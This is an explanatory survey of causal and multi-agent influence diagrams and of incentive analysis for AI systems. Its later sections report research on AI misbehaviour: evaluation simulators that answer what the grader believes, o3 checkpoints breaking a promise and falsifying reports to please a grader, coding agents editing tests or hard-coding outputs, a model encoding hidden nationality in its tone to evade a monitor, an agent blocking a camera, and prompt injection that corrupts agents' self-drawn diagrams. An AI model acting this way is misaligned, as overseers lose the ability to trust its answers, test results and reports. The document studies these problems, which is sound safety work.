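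Daphne Koller and Brian Milch extended influence diagrams to several agents in *Multi-Agent Influence Diagrams for Representing and Solving Games* (2003). A multi-agent influence diagram (MAID) has the usual chance, decision and utility nodes, but each decision node and each utility node belongs to a particular agent. Each agent chooses policies for its own decisions to maximise the expected sum of its own utility nodes.

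### When one policy matters to another

One decision is *strategically relevant* to another if an agent needs to know the policy at the first to find the best policy at the second. In an example from an earlier version of the paper (2001), a tree in Bob's garden blocks Alice's view of the ocean, and she considers poisoning it. Bob can't see whether she has poisoned the tree, but he can see whether it is sick, and he can call a tree doctor. Alice needs to know Bob's policy because a doctor might save the tree, but Bob doesn't need to know hers, because in this model the tree's chances of survival depend only on whether it is sick, whatever the cause.

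The graphical test is the one for soluble diagrams, with an extra parent $\Pi_{D'}$ for the policy at $D'$. That decision can be relevant to $D$ if and only if

$$\Pi_{D'} \not\perp U^{D} \mid \mathrm{Pa}_D \cup \{D\}$$

where $U^D$ now contains only those descendants of $D$ that are utility nodes of the agent choosing $D$. Koller and Milch proved that the test is sound and complete.

An agent that sees another agent's decision may still need to know that agent's policy. Suppose one card player looks at a card and decides whether to bet, and a second player sees only the bet. Observing the bet opens the collider in the path policy → bet ← card → payoff, so the second player needs to know how often the first one bluffs.

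### The shop and the customer

Everitt and colleagues describe a small game in *Progress on Causal Influence Diagrams*. A shop knows whether it is overstocked and decides whether to charge full or half price. A customer sees the price, knows how much they want the product, and decides whether to buy it. An overstocked shop that makes no sale pays extra rent.

To solve the game, suppose the full price is 10, the half price is 5 and the extra rent is 4. The product is worth 11 to a keen customer and 7 to a lukewarm one. Customers are keen with probability 0.6, and the shop is overstocked half the time.

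| Outcome | Shop's utility | Customer's utility |
|---|---|---|
| Sale at full price | 10 | 1 if keen, −3 if lukewarm |
| Sale at half price | 5 | 6 if keen, 2 if lukewarm |
| No sale, normal stock | 0 | 0 |
| No sale, overstocked | −4 | 0 |

A set of policies is a *Nash equilibrium* if no agent could do better by changing only its own policy. We can find one equilibrium by working backwards. A keen customer buys at either price, and a lukewarm one buys only at half price. With normal stock, the shop averages 6 at full price and 5 at half price, so it charges full price. When it is overstocked, the possible rent reduces the full-price average to 4.4, so it charges half price. Overall, the shop averages 5.5 and the customer 2.5.

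In another equilibrium, the customer's policy is to refuse the full price, however much they want the product. The shop always charges half price, which gives it 5 and the customer an average of 4.4. The shop can't gain by raising its price, because nobody would buy. The customer can't gain by changing policy either, because the shop never charges the full price. But the customer's threat to refuse isn't credible, since a keen customer who faced the full price would gain 1 by paying it.

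Game theorists usually rule out empty threats by requiring a *subgame-perfect equilibrium*. Its policies must form a Nash equilibrium in every subgame, which is a part of the game that agents can solve separately. In a game tree, a subgame must start from a single point and must not separate situations that an agent can't tell apart. The tree for the shop game has no subgame smaller than the whole game, because the customer doesn't know the stock level and the shop doesn't know the customer's wish. Subgame perfection in the tree therefore doesn't rule out the threat.

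No arrow in the six-node diagram leads from the stock level to the customer's utility, so once customers know the price, they don't need to know the shop's stock or pricing policy to decide whether to buy. In *Equilibrium Refinements for Multi-Agent Influence Diagrams*, Hammond, Fox and colleagues (2021) use this kind of independence to define subgames for diagrams. The customer's wish, decision and utility form a subgame for each price. In the full-price subgame, a keen customer must buy, so no subgame-perfect equilibrium includes the threat.

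This depends on the missing arrow. If an overstocked shop's goods were close to their expiry date, a low price would be evidence of poor quality. The customer would then need to know the shop's policy, so the customer's decision would no longer form a separate subgame.

Hammond and colleagues proved that every subgame in a tree has a counterpart in the corresponding diagram, so the diagram's version of subgame perfection is at least as strict. Like decision trees, game trees can be exponentially larger than the matching diagrams. Trees can still be the better choice for lopsided games, such as those that end immediately after some moves and continue for a long time after others.

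Subgame perfection can leave more than one equilibrium. In another example from Hammond and colleagues, two governments' security algorithms each decide whether to launch a cyberattack. There is one equilibrium in which both attack and another in which neither does. If each side allows for a small chance that the other will attack by mistake, only the equilibrium in which both attack remains.

### Interventions before and after agents choose

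In *Reasoning about Causality in Games*, Hammond, Fox and colleagues (2023) call a MAID with only causal arrows a *causal game*. A *structural causal game* extends the structural causal influence model (SCIM) to several agents.

In both kinds of game, someone who changes one agent's situation may also change how the others behave. To represent this, Hammond and colleagues use a *mechanised graph*, which gives every node an extra parent for the mechanism that sets it. For a decision, the mechanism is the agent's policy. For any other node, it is the function or probability distribution. Arrows between mechanisms show what each agent takes into account when choosing a policy. In the shop game, such arrows lead to the shop's policy from the customer's policy, the proportion of keen customers and the shop's own profit function. (Researchers also use mechanised graphs to work out which parts of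 a system are agents.)

An intervention before agents choose their policies changes a mechanism, and the agents adapt. An intervention afterwards changes only the ordinary node, and the policies stay as they were. Suppose the shop's landlord waives the extra rent:

- **After the shop has chosen its policy:** prices don't change, and the customer still averages 2.5.
- **Before the shop chooses:** the shop has no reason to discount when it is overstocked, so it always charges full price. The customer's average falls to 0.6.

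Hammond and colleagues use a job market to show how far the two can differ. Half the workers are hard-working and half are lazy. Getting a job adds 5 to any worker's payoff, while going to university subtracts 1 from a hard-working worker's payoff and 2 from a lazy worker's. The firm wants to hire hard-working people but sees only whether applicants went to university.

Suppose someone forces a worker to go to university after the firm has chosen its policy. In one type of equilibrium, nobody normally goes to university, so the firm does equally well whether its policy is to hire graduates or to reject them. The forced worker's average utility can therefore be anything from −1.5 to 3.5. Now suppose a lottery sends half of all workers to university, and the firm knows this before it chooses. A degree then provides no information about temperament, the firm hires everyone, and workers' average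 utility is 4.25.

The 2023 paper also models a proposal by the UK's Financial Conduct Authority to stop home insurers from charging existing customers more than new ones. Insurers would know about the ban when setting prices, so the ban is an intervention made before agents choose their policies. The model has two insurers, who pay £206 to provide an insurance policy that customers value at £296. Switching costs £38 for 72% of customers, and the rest never switch.

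Without the ban, insurers in the model charge new customers £206 and existing ones £244. With the ban, according to Hammond and colleagues, one insurer charges everyone £288 and the other £250. The average customer's benefit falls from £52 to about £23, although the regulator expected customers to gain.

However, the prices with the ban don't seem to be an equilibrium of the game as described. The more expensive insurer's customers who can switch would be indifferent between the two offers. If they stay, the cheaper insurer could profitably cut its price by £1 to attract them. If they leave, the more expensive insurer could profitably cut its price by £1 to keep them. The example therefore shows how to pose such a question, but is weak evidence that the ban would backfire.

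Counterfactuals raise a further problem. Suppose the shop has always charged half price because of the customer's threat. Would it have charged full price without the extra rent? It would not have if the customer's policy had stayed the same, but it might have if the agents had reached a different equilibrium. By default, Hammond and colleagues recompute every policy and report the answer for each possible equilibrium, but they also describe keeping any policy the change could not have affected.

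Some interventions are visible to only some of the agents. *Characterising Interventions in Causal Games* (2024) extends the theory to these cases and proves that a small set of basic operations can produce every valid causal intervention. *A Principle of Targeted Intervention for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses interventions made before policy choice to guide a group of learning agents towards a desired outcome.

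### Agents that forget

A Nash equilibrium may not exist if agents forget things and randomise separately at each decision. *On Imperfect Recall in Multi-Agent Influence Diagrams* (Fox, MacDermott and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes two kinds of imperfect recall. A *forgetful* agent can't remember what it observed or chose earlier, while an *absent-minded* agent can't remember whether it has already made a decision.

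In one example of forgetfulness, Alice and Bob each choose a side of a coin. Say that Alice wins if the sides match and Bob wins if they differ. Bob must submit his choice in advance and confirm it on the day, and he loses if his two choices disagree. By then he has forgotten what he submitted. If he randomises separately each time, he risks making two different choices, so he always does best by settling on one side. Alice can then win every time by choosing the same side, which gives Bob a reason to switch, so no pair of policies is stable.

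An equilibrium does exist if Bob can use a *mixed policy*, which means randomising once at the start and following the result at both steps. A team of software agents that can't communicate could do this by sharing a random number in advance.

The absent-minded driver puzzle has the opposite solution. The driver gets 0 for taking the first exit from a motorway, 4 for taking the second and 1 for taking neither, but can't tell the exits apart or remember passing one. If the driver randomises once and makes the same choice at both exits, they can't reach the second exit and take it, so they average at most 1. Randomising separately at each exit, with a 2/3 probability of driving on, gives an average of 4/3.

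Forgetfulness and absent-mindedness, the two kinds of imperfect recall, can have the same ordinary graph. In the mechanised graph, a forgetful agent has a separate policy node for each decision, while an absent-minded agent has one policy node with arrows to several decisions.

### Agents with different beliefs

The agents in an ordinary MAID all know which game they are playing. This assumption often fails in practice. For example, during a test, an AI system may wrongly believe that real customers are using it, or its evaluators may not realise that it suspects a test.

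In *Higher-Order Belief in Incomplete Information MAIDs*, Foxabbott, Subramani and Ward (2025) describe multi-agent influence diagrams in which agents can have different beliefs about the game and about one another's beliefs. Their running example is a hypothetical AI agent under evaluation. They prove that these diagrams are equivalent to a type of game tree in which agents need not start from the same probabilities. The usual equilibrium concepts therefore still apply, but Foxabbott and colleagues think they are often unrealistic, because agents with different starting beliefs may not know that the others are rational.

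They instead propose a solution based on repeated best responses. Roughly, each agent predicts what the others will do from its beliefs about *their* beliefs, then chooses its best response. In the shop game, this could make the empty threat work again. A shop that wrongly believes customers will refuse the full price always charges half price, so it never discovers its mistake.

### Which incentive concepts carry over

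Researchers have extended some of the theory of incentives to several agents. According to Hammond and colleagues' 2021 paper, Avi Pfeffer and Ya'akov Gal had already identified four reasons why an agent in a MAID might care about its decision, and given a graphical test for each. A 2023 paper by Ward, Everitt and colleagues, listed on the website of the Causal Incentives research group, defines deception and gives graphical criteria for it. Hammond and colleagues' 2023 paper has worked examples of blame, intention, incentives and fairness in causal games. It does not extend the sound and complete tests for the four main incentive concepts to several agents, and no such extension seems to have appeared since.

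One obstacle is that information can be harmful. A single agent can always ignore an observation, so its value of information is never negative. In the shop game, suppose that customers must decide without knowing whether they are keen. The product is worth 9.4 to them on average, so they refuse to pay the full price of 10. The shop therefore always charges half price, and customers gain 4.4 on average. If customers learn whether they are keen before deciding, their average gain falls to 2.5, because the shop can now profit from charging keen customers the full price. The value of this information is therefore −1.9.

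The loss occurs only because the shop knows what customers can observe and adapts its prices. If customers secretly learned their wishes after the shop had chosen its policy, they would still pay half price and average 4.4, so the information would be worth zero. A definition for several agents therefore has to specify whether the information link is added before or after the other agents choose.

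The other main obstacle is that a game can have several equilibria. A response incentive exists when *every* optimal policy responds to a variable. In the shop game's subgame-perfect equilibrium, the price responds to the stock level, but in the equilibrium with the empty threat, it doesn't. Extending this definition to games requires deciding whether an incentive must be present in every equilibrium, in at least one, or only in those that meet a stricter standard. Subgame perfection leaves only one equilibrium in the shop game, but other games have several subgame-perfect equilibria.

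*Equilibrium Causal Games* (2026) includes a rule for selecting an equilibrium in the model itself. Each agent's best-response condition becomes an equation in a structural causal model, and the game is solved again after each intervention. A causal question can then have a single answer, but that answer is only as reliable as the selection rule. Nobody designs such a rule for competing companies' AI systems, so modellers would have to infer it from how the systems behave.

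Other recent work still starts with one agent. *The Design and Composition of Structural Causal Decision Processes* (Benthall and Lujan, 2026) builds decision models from parts that modellers can analyse separately and then connect. Benthall and Lujan intend to use these models for economies with both people and AI systems, but leave the extension to several agents for future work.

*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) makes the more basic objection that this approach assumes other agents' decisions have no causal effect on an agent's utility function. A recommender that changes what its users want would break this assumption. A modeller can add a node for the users' preferences, as in the earlier diagrams, and let posts affect it. But if the users are agents too, the modeller must still specify whether they are trying to satisfy their present preferences or their later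 ones.

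## Whether a trained system follows its diagram

The incentive results so far apply to systems that act optimally for the utility in their diagram, in the environment the diagram represents. A trained system may not fit this description. Its designers may have drawn the wrong part of it as the decision-maker, it may have learned a different causal model of its environment, or it may pursue a different goal.

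A trained system may also fall short of the optimum, which matters most when an incentive is weak. For example, if a grade predictor's record of the school is right 70% of the time, race adds only about 0.02 to its accuracy, so a trained predictor could ignore race and still be almost optimal.

### Finding the agents by experiment

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar et al., 2022) defines an agent as a system that would change its policy if its actions had different effects. A firm that sets prices to maximise profit is an agent, because it would change them if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe is not, because it would stay the same size if the pipe were wider.

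Their test uses a mechanised graph, with a node for each variable's mechanism. In their example, a mouse starts in the middle of three squares and chooses to go left or right ($D$). The floor is icy, so its final position ($X$) matches its choice only 75% of the time. The cheese is on the right 90% of the time, and the mouse's utility ($U$) is 1 if it gets the cheese. The mouse therefore gets the cheese with probability $0.75 \times 0.9 + 0.25 \times 0.1 = 0.70$ if it chooses right, and 0.30 if it chooses left.

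The experimenter doesn't know in advance which variable is the decision, and finds out as follows:

1. **Look for arrows between mechanisms.** Hold everything fixed except two mechanisms, change one, and see whether the other responds. If the cheese is now usually on the left and the mouse has enough trials to notice, it switches to going left. It also switches if the ice becomes so slippery that it usually ends up on the wrong side. The mouse's policy therefore has incoming arrows from the mechanisms for $U$ and $X$.
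2. **Separate ends from means.** Make the cheese independent of the mouse's position. The mouse then stops adapting to the ice, so it cared about its position only as a means to the cheese. The arrow from the mechanism for $U$ has no such dependence, because $U$ has no further effects to remove.
3. **Check that the adaptation has a purpose.** Make the mouse's position independent of its choice. The mouse no longer has any reason to respond to where the cheese is, which confirms that it was adapting because of what its choice could achieve.
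4. **Label the variables.** An arrow that passes both checks leads from the mechanism of a utility to the mechanism of a decision. Here it leads from $U$ to $D$, so the diagram is $D \to X \to U$, with $X$ as a chance node.

In the comments on his forum post *Discovering Agents* (2022), Zac Kenton roughly estimates that the running time grows with the square of the number of variables. The mouse example has six variables, counting mechanisms, so there are 30 ordered pairs to test. But each pair may need testing under many settings of the other variables, and the number of settings grows exponentially. If a system adapts only through training, a single test could also require a new training run.

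Kenton and colleagues prove that the procedure recovers the correct diagram under several assumptions. One is that every agent acts optimally after every change to the mechanisms, so the procedure can't independently check whether agents act optimally. Another is that agents have separate utilities. In cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, where a person and a robot share a reward, the procedure wrongly treats them as one agent.

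Carey objected in the same comments that someone must decide which parts of a physical system count as a policy before the procedure can be used. It is unclear, for example, whether a spinal reflex counts. Everitt replied that repeated interactions give a natural way to separate mechanisms from ordinary variables, and that a reflex inherits its agency from evolution, which would have produced a different reflex in a different world. He thought the work's main value was conceptual clarity, whether or not the algorithms were practical.

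The same reasoning applies to trained systems. A policy that no longer learns usually won't adapt when its actions start to have different effects, but training in the changed environment would have produced a different policy. Kenton and colleagues therefore generally count the training process, rather than the finished policy, as the agent.

This affects the proposal to reward a recommender for clicks predicted from a model of users' original opinions. If designers train the click predictor on ordinary records of what users did, a change in how users' opinions react to posts would change the records, then the predictor, and then the recommender's policy. By Kenton and colleagues' standard, the recommender is influencing opinions in a goal-directed way, even though its ordinary diagram has no path from influenced opinions to utility. They conclude that graphical incentive analysis is reliable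 only if no mechanism other than a policy depends on another mechanism. Everitt and colleagues intended the predictor to be trained on posts offered individually, which is meant to avoid this dependence.

Another mistake is to leave out an agent. In actor-critic learning, a critic predicts the reward of each action and an actor chooses the action with the best prediction. Paul Christiano pointed out that a diagram can seem reasonable while treating only the critic as an agent, with accurate predictions as its utility. That diagram has no path from the critic's predictions through the environment to its utility, so it rules out any incentive to influence the environment. Yet the system as a whole chooses actions that influence the environment to get reward. Kenton and colleagues' procedure identifies both the actor and the critic as agents, so the single-agent test doesn't apply. A coarser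 diagram that treats the pair as one agent does show the incentive.

### What good performance implies about causal knowledge

Even with the right agents in the diagram, a system may have learned a causal model of its environment that differs from the diagram's. *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) proves that this can't happen if the system performs well enough under a sufficiently wide range of changes to the environment. For almost all diagrams that meet the paper's assumptions, anyone who knows the system's policy under each change can reconstruct the causal graph and probabilities of everything upstream of utility. If the policies are slightly suboptimal, the errors in the reconstructed probabilities grow in proportion to the shortfall, and some weak causal links may be undetectable.

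The grade predictor shows how the reconstruction works. Students at weak schools get low grades with probability 0.7. Suppose the predictor sees no inputs about a student, but knows that with probability $q$ the student attends a weak school, and that otherwise someone sets the grade to high. Predicting a low grade is right with probability $0.7q$, and predicting a high grade with probability $1 - 0.7q$. An optimal predictor therefore switches its prediction at

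$$q = \frac{1}{2 \times 0.7} = \frac{5}{7}$$

An observer who finds this switching point can calculate the 0.7 from it. Repeating the experiment with good schools gives a different probability, which shows that the school affects the grade. The predictor must have had this information to switch at the right points.

The theorem requires the system to adapt to changes in every relevant variable, although the system may be told what has changed. It also assumes that the decision doesn't affect utility by changing the environment. This assumption holds for the grade predictor but not for the recommender. *Agents Robust to Distribution Shifts Learn Causal World Models Even Under Mediation* (Ceriscioli and Mohan, 2025) extends the result to agents whose actions affect their environment.

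A shorter version of their work, Ceriscioli and Mohan's *Causal Discovery with Adaptable AI Agents* (2025), gives an algorithm for the reconstruction and works through an example that also switches at 5/7. (It describes the utility as "D AND Y", but the numbers are for a reward when D and Y match.) The algorithm doesn't recover the probabilities of variables that the decision directly affects. In the recommender, these include users' opinions after they see the posts, which someone worried about manipulation would most want to know about.

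*General agents contain world models* (2025) proves that an agent that maximizes only immediate reward can act optimally without learning how its actions change the state of the environment.

Usually, we can observe a system's behavior only in the environment where it was trained or tested. In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) study how much that behavior reveals about what the system will do elsewhere. They assume that we know the system's utility, that it acts optimally according to its own causal model, and that this model correctly predicts the effects of its decisions in the original environment.

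In their example, a medical AI chooses between two treatments. Treatment A succeeds for 60% of patients and treatment B for 40%. The AI then has to treat patients who also take a drug that fixes their blood pressure at a level previously found in 40% of patients. Two causal models fit all the earlier data, including the effects of both treatments, but disagree about these patients:

| | Treatment A succeeds | Treatment B succeeds |
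|---|---|---|
| Original environment, both models | 60% | 40% |
| With the drug, first model | 80% | 20% |
| With the drug, second model | 40% | 80% |

An observer can't tell which model the AI has learned, so they can't predict which treatment it will choose. Bellot and colleagues derive the exact limits on what the AI could believe. Here, its estimate of treatment A's advantage in success probability could be anywhere from −0.4 to 0.8. An observer could rule out one of the treatments only if this range excluded zero.

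The range is narrower when the new conditions were already common. Its width here is 1.2, twice the share of patients who didn't originally have the new blood pressure level. If 90% had already had that level, the width would be 0.2. Bellot and colleagues also show that an AI's behavior alone isn't enough to determine whether it considers its decisions fair or harmful, since those judgements depend on counterfactuals in its model.

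### Goals that training cannot tell apart

A system can have an accurate causal model and still pursue the wrong goal. The CoinRun agent, for example, ran past a relocated coin because getting the coin and reaching the end of the level had always happened together in training.

Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, use causal influence diagrams to study this problem in systems that answer questions. Their example is an AI that reports on the weather using measurements of temperature, rainfall and wind speed. An answer is *truthful* if it matches the actual weather. It is *honest* if it gives the value that the AI considers most likely, given what it has observed. Formally, an answer $y$ to a question about $Y$ is honest if

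$$P_A(Y = y \mid \mathrm{pa}_D) \geq P_A(Y = \hat{y} \mid \mathrm{pa}_D) \quad \text{for every } \hat{y}$$

where $P_A$ stands for the probabilities in the AI's own model. Suppose the wind gauge jams and always shows no wind. An AI that doesn't know about the fault may honestly report a calm day during a gale. An AI that knows about it would have to infer the wind from the other measurements.

Developers can't directly reward honesty if they have no access to the AI's beliefs, but they can reward correct answers. Friedl and colleagues prove that, in suitable environments, a capable enough AI with enough information is honest exactly when it is truthful. Rewarding correct answers therefore looks like a promising way to train honesty.

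The difficulty arises with questions whose answers the developers can't check directly. Suppose they have no measurements of sunshine, so an evaluator infers it from the weather reports and happens to be right about every report used in training. In a colder country, the same evaluator mistakes clear, frosty days for cloudy ones. Let $Y$ be the actual amount of sunshine, $E$ the evaluator's conclusion and $D$ the AI's answer. Training can't distinguish between these two goals:

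$$U = 1 \text{ if } D = Y \qquad\qquad \tilde{U} = 1 \text{ if } D = E$$

An AI with either goal gets full reward in training. On a frosty day in the colder country, an AI with the first goal answers "sunny" and one with the second answers "cloudy", even if it knows the sun is shining. Friedl and colleagues call the second AI an *evaluation simulator*.

Their impossibility theorem generalises this example. Suppose that the evaluator is always right in training but would be wrong in some other conditions, and that the training method could produce any AI that performs optimally in training. Then the method may produce an evaluation simulator. If the evaluator instead makes predictable mistakes in training, the result is worse, because every AI that performs optimally will copy those mistakes and so be dishonest.

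The first theorem rules out a guarantee of honesty, but doesn't imply that dishonesty is likely. Its central assumption is that training doesn't favor one AI over another that performs equally well. Real training methods may favor one of the two goals, for example because it is easier to learn. Developers could also base feedback on the AI's internal workings, which Friedl and colleagues suggest exploring. Their analysis covers only questions about the values of variables, and assumes that the AI and its developers divide the world into the same variables. The result about predictable mistakes also relies on Richens and Everitt's assumption that the decision doesn't influence utility through the environment.

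The two goals need different diagrams, because the utility node depends on the actual weather in one and on the evaluator's conclusion in the other. If the diagram shows the reward used in training, an evaluation simulator follows it, and an honest AI departs from it when the evaluator is wrong. A system that follows its diagram is therefore more predictable, but not necessarily safer.

### Does training favor the grader's goal?

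Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, tested whether training makes language models more or less *reward-seeking*. They call a model reward-seeking to the extent that its behavior depends on what it believes its grader rewards. Their method resembles Kenton and colleagues' test in that they change what the model believes about the grader and check whether its behavior adapts.

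Researchers trained one copy of a model on synthetic articles, memos and papers describing a grader that rewards one style of code and users who prefer another. They trained a second copy on documents with the two preferences swapped. If both copies write in the style they believe the grader rewards, the grader's preference is affecting their code more than the users' preference is. Describing only the grader's preference didn't work, because models inferred that other people wanted the same thing. The researchers kept the preferences out of the prompt because a model might recognise them there as a test.

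To check the method, Højmark and colleagues trained three versions of gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model: one to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. The measurements mostly identified the right target. The exception was the version trained to please users, which slightly favoured the grader over users on three of four sets of tasks. They attribute this to weak training, noting that the original model already leaned towards the grader.

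They then tested four checkpoints from a reinforcement learning run for OpenAI's o3 model that focused on capabilities and included no safety training. Across 14 coding evaluations, the models' average tendency to side with the grader rose during the run. The balance between users, OpenAI's leadership and a fictional EU law changed comparatively little, which suggests that the models weren't simply becoming more responsive to authority in general. The rise was clear on short Python tasks but mixed on more realistic programming exercises.

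Another experiment tested honesty instead of coding style. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain file-editing tool, then either keep the promise or break it to finish its task. In each condition, the documents described OpenAI's leadership as having the opposite preference to the grader's.

| Checkpoint | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded finishing the task | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded honesty |
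|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The late checkpoint's honesty depended heavily on what it believed the grader rewarded. The pattern was similar in a second task, where the model could falsify reports to a regulator. In one transcript, the late checkpoint recalled that leadership wanted honesty, reasoned that the grader would run unit tests, and broke its promise in order to pass them.

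Later checkpoints might have learned the documents better, or reasoned for longer and so been more likely to recall them. Højmark and colleagues examined these and other explanations and found that none adequately accounted for the results. Models that other researchers had trained to exploit flaws in their grading also became more sensitive to the grader. On one choice of coding style, the average shift towards the grader's preference rose from 33 to 86 percentage points for gpt-oss-120b, but only from 2 to 15 for Kimi K2.5, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot.

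These results are evidence against the assumption that training does not favor one goal over another, at least for this run of o3. They also suggest that, for models like the late checkpoint, a diagram that uses the grader's score as utility predicts behavior better than one that uses the developers' intentions. But different settings may require different diagrams for the same model. Højmark and colleagues point out that a model might reason about graders on programming tasks that resemble its training, but rely on simpler habits to satisfy users in ordinary conversation.

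## Use with language models and deployed systems

To apply incentive analysis to a language-model agent, a designer first has to draw the agent's deployment as a diagram. Coding agents are a good place to start, because much of what affects their reward is in files, and file permissions show which of those files an agent can change.

### A coding agent rewarded for passing tests

Suppose a coding agent reads a task description and some tests, then edits files. Its reward is 1 if all the tests pass afterwards and 0 otherwise. The diagram can treat everything the agent does in a session as one decision, *edits*. Reward is the utility node, and the chance nodes are the task, the original tests, the code, the graded tests and the test result. The tests have two nodes because the agent sees the originals before acting and may change them before grading.

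The diagram has nine arrows:

- task → edits and original tests → edits, which are information links
- task → original tests → graded tests
- edits → code and edits → graded tests, because the agent can write to both
- code → test result, graded tests → test result and test result → reward

The four graphical tests then give these answers:

| Node | Value of information | Response incentive | Value of control | Instrumental control incentive |
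|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Original tests | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Graded tests | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Code, test result, reward | No | No | Yes | Yes |

The agent may gain by editing the tests, through the path edits → graded tests → test result → reward. A less obvious problem, in the first row, is that the task description has no value of information once the agent has seen the tests, because the task affects reward only through the tests. An optimal agent can therefore ignore any part of the user's request that the tests don't check.

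Removing the agent's write access to the tests deletes the arrow from edits to graded tests, which removes the instrumental control incentive on the graded tests. The graded tests still have value of control, so the agent would gain from any new tool that let it change them. They also now have value of information, because they no longer depend on what the agent does.

The task description still has no value of information. Designers can give it some by also grading with hidden tests based on the description. This adds an arrow from the task to the graded tests, so the agent can learn something about its reward from the description that it can't learn from the visible tests.

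None of these changes rewards the agent for code that does what the user wanted. A node for whether the code works as intended would have arrows from the task and the code, but no arrow to the test result. The diagram therefore rules out an instrumental control incentive on that node, as it does for the correctness of answers that a rater can't check. The agent may write working code because that is a good way to pass the tests, but a lookup table of expected outputs earns reward along the same path.

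The graph also doesn't show how much the agent gains from write access. If editing the tests always works, write access raises the pass rate by 30 percentage points for an agent whose honest code passes 70% of the time, but by only 1 point for an agent whose honest code passes 99% of the time. The analysis also depends on listing the agent's permissions correctly. If the agent can still change the program that runs the tests, that program needs a node too, and the agent may have an incentive to control it.

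*PyCID* (Fox, Everitt and colleagues, 2021) is an open-source Python library that automates these steps. The user lists the arrows and names the decision and utility nodes, and the library finds which nodes admit each of the four incentives. The user can then delete an arrow with one command and run the tests again. If the user also supplies probabilities, PyCID can find the optimal policy, its expected utility, the effects of interventions and the numerical value of an observation. It can also find Nash equilibria when there are several agents.

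According to its page, the Causal Incentives project's *PyCID* library analyzes incentives in diagrams with one decision, so the example above treats a whole session as one choice. The library checks the graph someone has drawn and can't detect a missing arrow.

### Giving the diagram to the agent

In *Enhancing LLM Agent Safety via Causal Influence Prompting*, Hahm, Jin and colleagues (2025) had language-model agents build their own diagrams before starting a task, using functions based on PyCID. A program checks each diagram for cycles and disconnected parts, and the researchers' software then turns it into text and adds it to the agent's prompt. At each step, the agent finds its place in the diagram, considers the likely consequences of its next action, and can update the diagram with what it has learned.

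In one test, a user asked an agent running on OpenAI's GPT-4o to share the most recent message on a phone, which contained a verification code. When given an ordinary safety prompt, the agent noted that it shouldn't share sensitive information but shared the message anyway. When given a diagram that included a utility node for privacy violations, it asked for the user's consent first.

The researchers compared the method with existing safety prompts on four models from 2024. The figures below are for RedCode-Exec, a benchmark with 4,050 cases of harmful code:

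| Model | Refused, safety prompt | Refused, diagram | Harm succeeded, safety prompt | Harm succeeded, diagram |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 31% | 47% | 54% | 42% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 26% | 48% | 46% | 34% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 42% | 51% | 43% | 37% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 22% | 35% | 60% | 52% |

The gain was larger in a test of agents operating phones, where GPT-4o refused 80% of high-risk tasks with the diagram, 54 percentage points more than with the safety prompt. Without updates to the diagram, the refusal rate fell to 37%, because some risks appeared only after the agent had started. In the code benchmark, where the danger was usually visible from the start, updates made almost no difference.

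Agents with diagrams were also somewhat less helpful. On low-risk phone tasks, success fell by up to 14%, mainly because agents asked for permission before reading text messages. Each action also cost about three times as much. Using a smaller model to draw the diagrams halved the cost on the code benchmark without making the agent less safe.

Hahm and colleagues also tested ten tasks in which a message or post contained malicious instructions. GPT-4o avoided the attack in one task with the safety prompt and in seven with the diagram. Gemini improved only from zero to one, and Qwen stayed at three. These two models sometimes added incorrect nodes to their diagrams in response to the malicious text, so attackers can also target a diagram that an agent draws for itself.

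This method uses diagrams very differently from the coding example. The agent lists outcomes it should care about as utility nodes, whether or not its training rewarded them. The method doesn't apply the graphical tests for incentives, and the experiments don't compare the diagrams with a plain list of the same risks. The benefit may therefore come mostly from making the agent write down possible harms and keep that record up to date.

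### Removing credit for later rewards

*MONA*, which trains each action only on its immediate reward and an overseer's approval, uses the diagrams in a more traditional way. According to its theorem, an agent "has" the incentives that the graphical test finds, although the test shows only that the diagram admits them. The safety argument relies on the theorem's other conclusion, that the agent has no incentive to influence later states or rewards, and this does follow from the graph.

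One experiment tested whether removing these incentives would prevent an agent from hiding information for later use. A Gemini 1.5 Flash model rewrote a loan application to remove the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected the loan using only the rewritten text. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality in that text. The researchers had biased the data so that nationality always predicted the correct decision, while the applicant's cash flow did so only 70% of the time.

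With ordinary reinforcement learning, the model learned to encode nationality in its tone. For example, it described the same finances more negatively when the applicant was English, whom it should reject, than when they were Welsh. Its decisions became more accurate than was possible without knowing the nationality. Under MONA, the rewriting step was not rewarded for the later decision, so the model had no incentive to encode nationality. Its decisions were about as accurate as possible without using nationality, and changing the stated nationality didn't affect them.

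The monitor did not make the ordinary model hide the information. In one run, the researchers accidentally rewarded mentions of nationality instead of penalising them, and the model still encoded nationality in its tone. They suspect that the model tended to avoid mentioning nationality before this training.

MONA almost always earns less training reward than ordinary reinforcement learning. How much less depends on the overseer. Suppose the overseer's approval equals the reward that an expert following policy $\pi$ would go on to collect, written $V_\pi(s')$ for the next state $s'$. MONA then chooses

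$$\pi_{\text{MONA}}(s) = \arg\max_a \big( r(s,a) + \mathbb{E}[V_\pi(s')] \big)$$

This is a standard way to improve a policy, so the resulting policy performs at least as well as the expert in every state, and optimally if the expert does. The drawback is that it misses good plans that the overseer doesn't recognise as good, such as AlphaGo's "Move 37", a winning move in a 2016 game of Go that expert players at first took for a mistake.

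A small gridworld shows the trade-off. The agent is supposed to push one block into a hole, but it can get more reward by using one block to obstruct a camera and then pushing both blocks into the hole. Agents that planned further ahead were more likely to obstruct the camera. But when the researchers added noise to the overseer's approval, agents had to plan further ahead to do the task at all.

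MONA also doesn't prevent cheating within one step. In its programming experiment, an agent could still write code that recognised each test and returned the expected output, like the lookup table in the coding example.

### Deception as an intended effect

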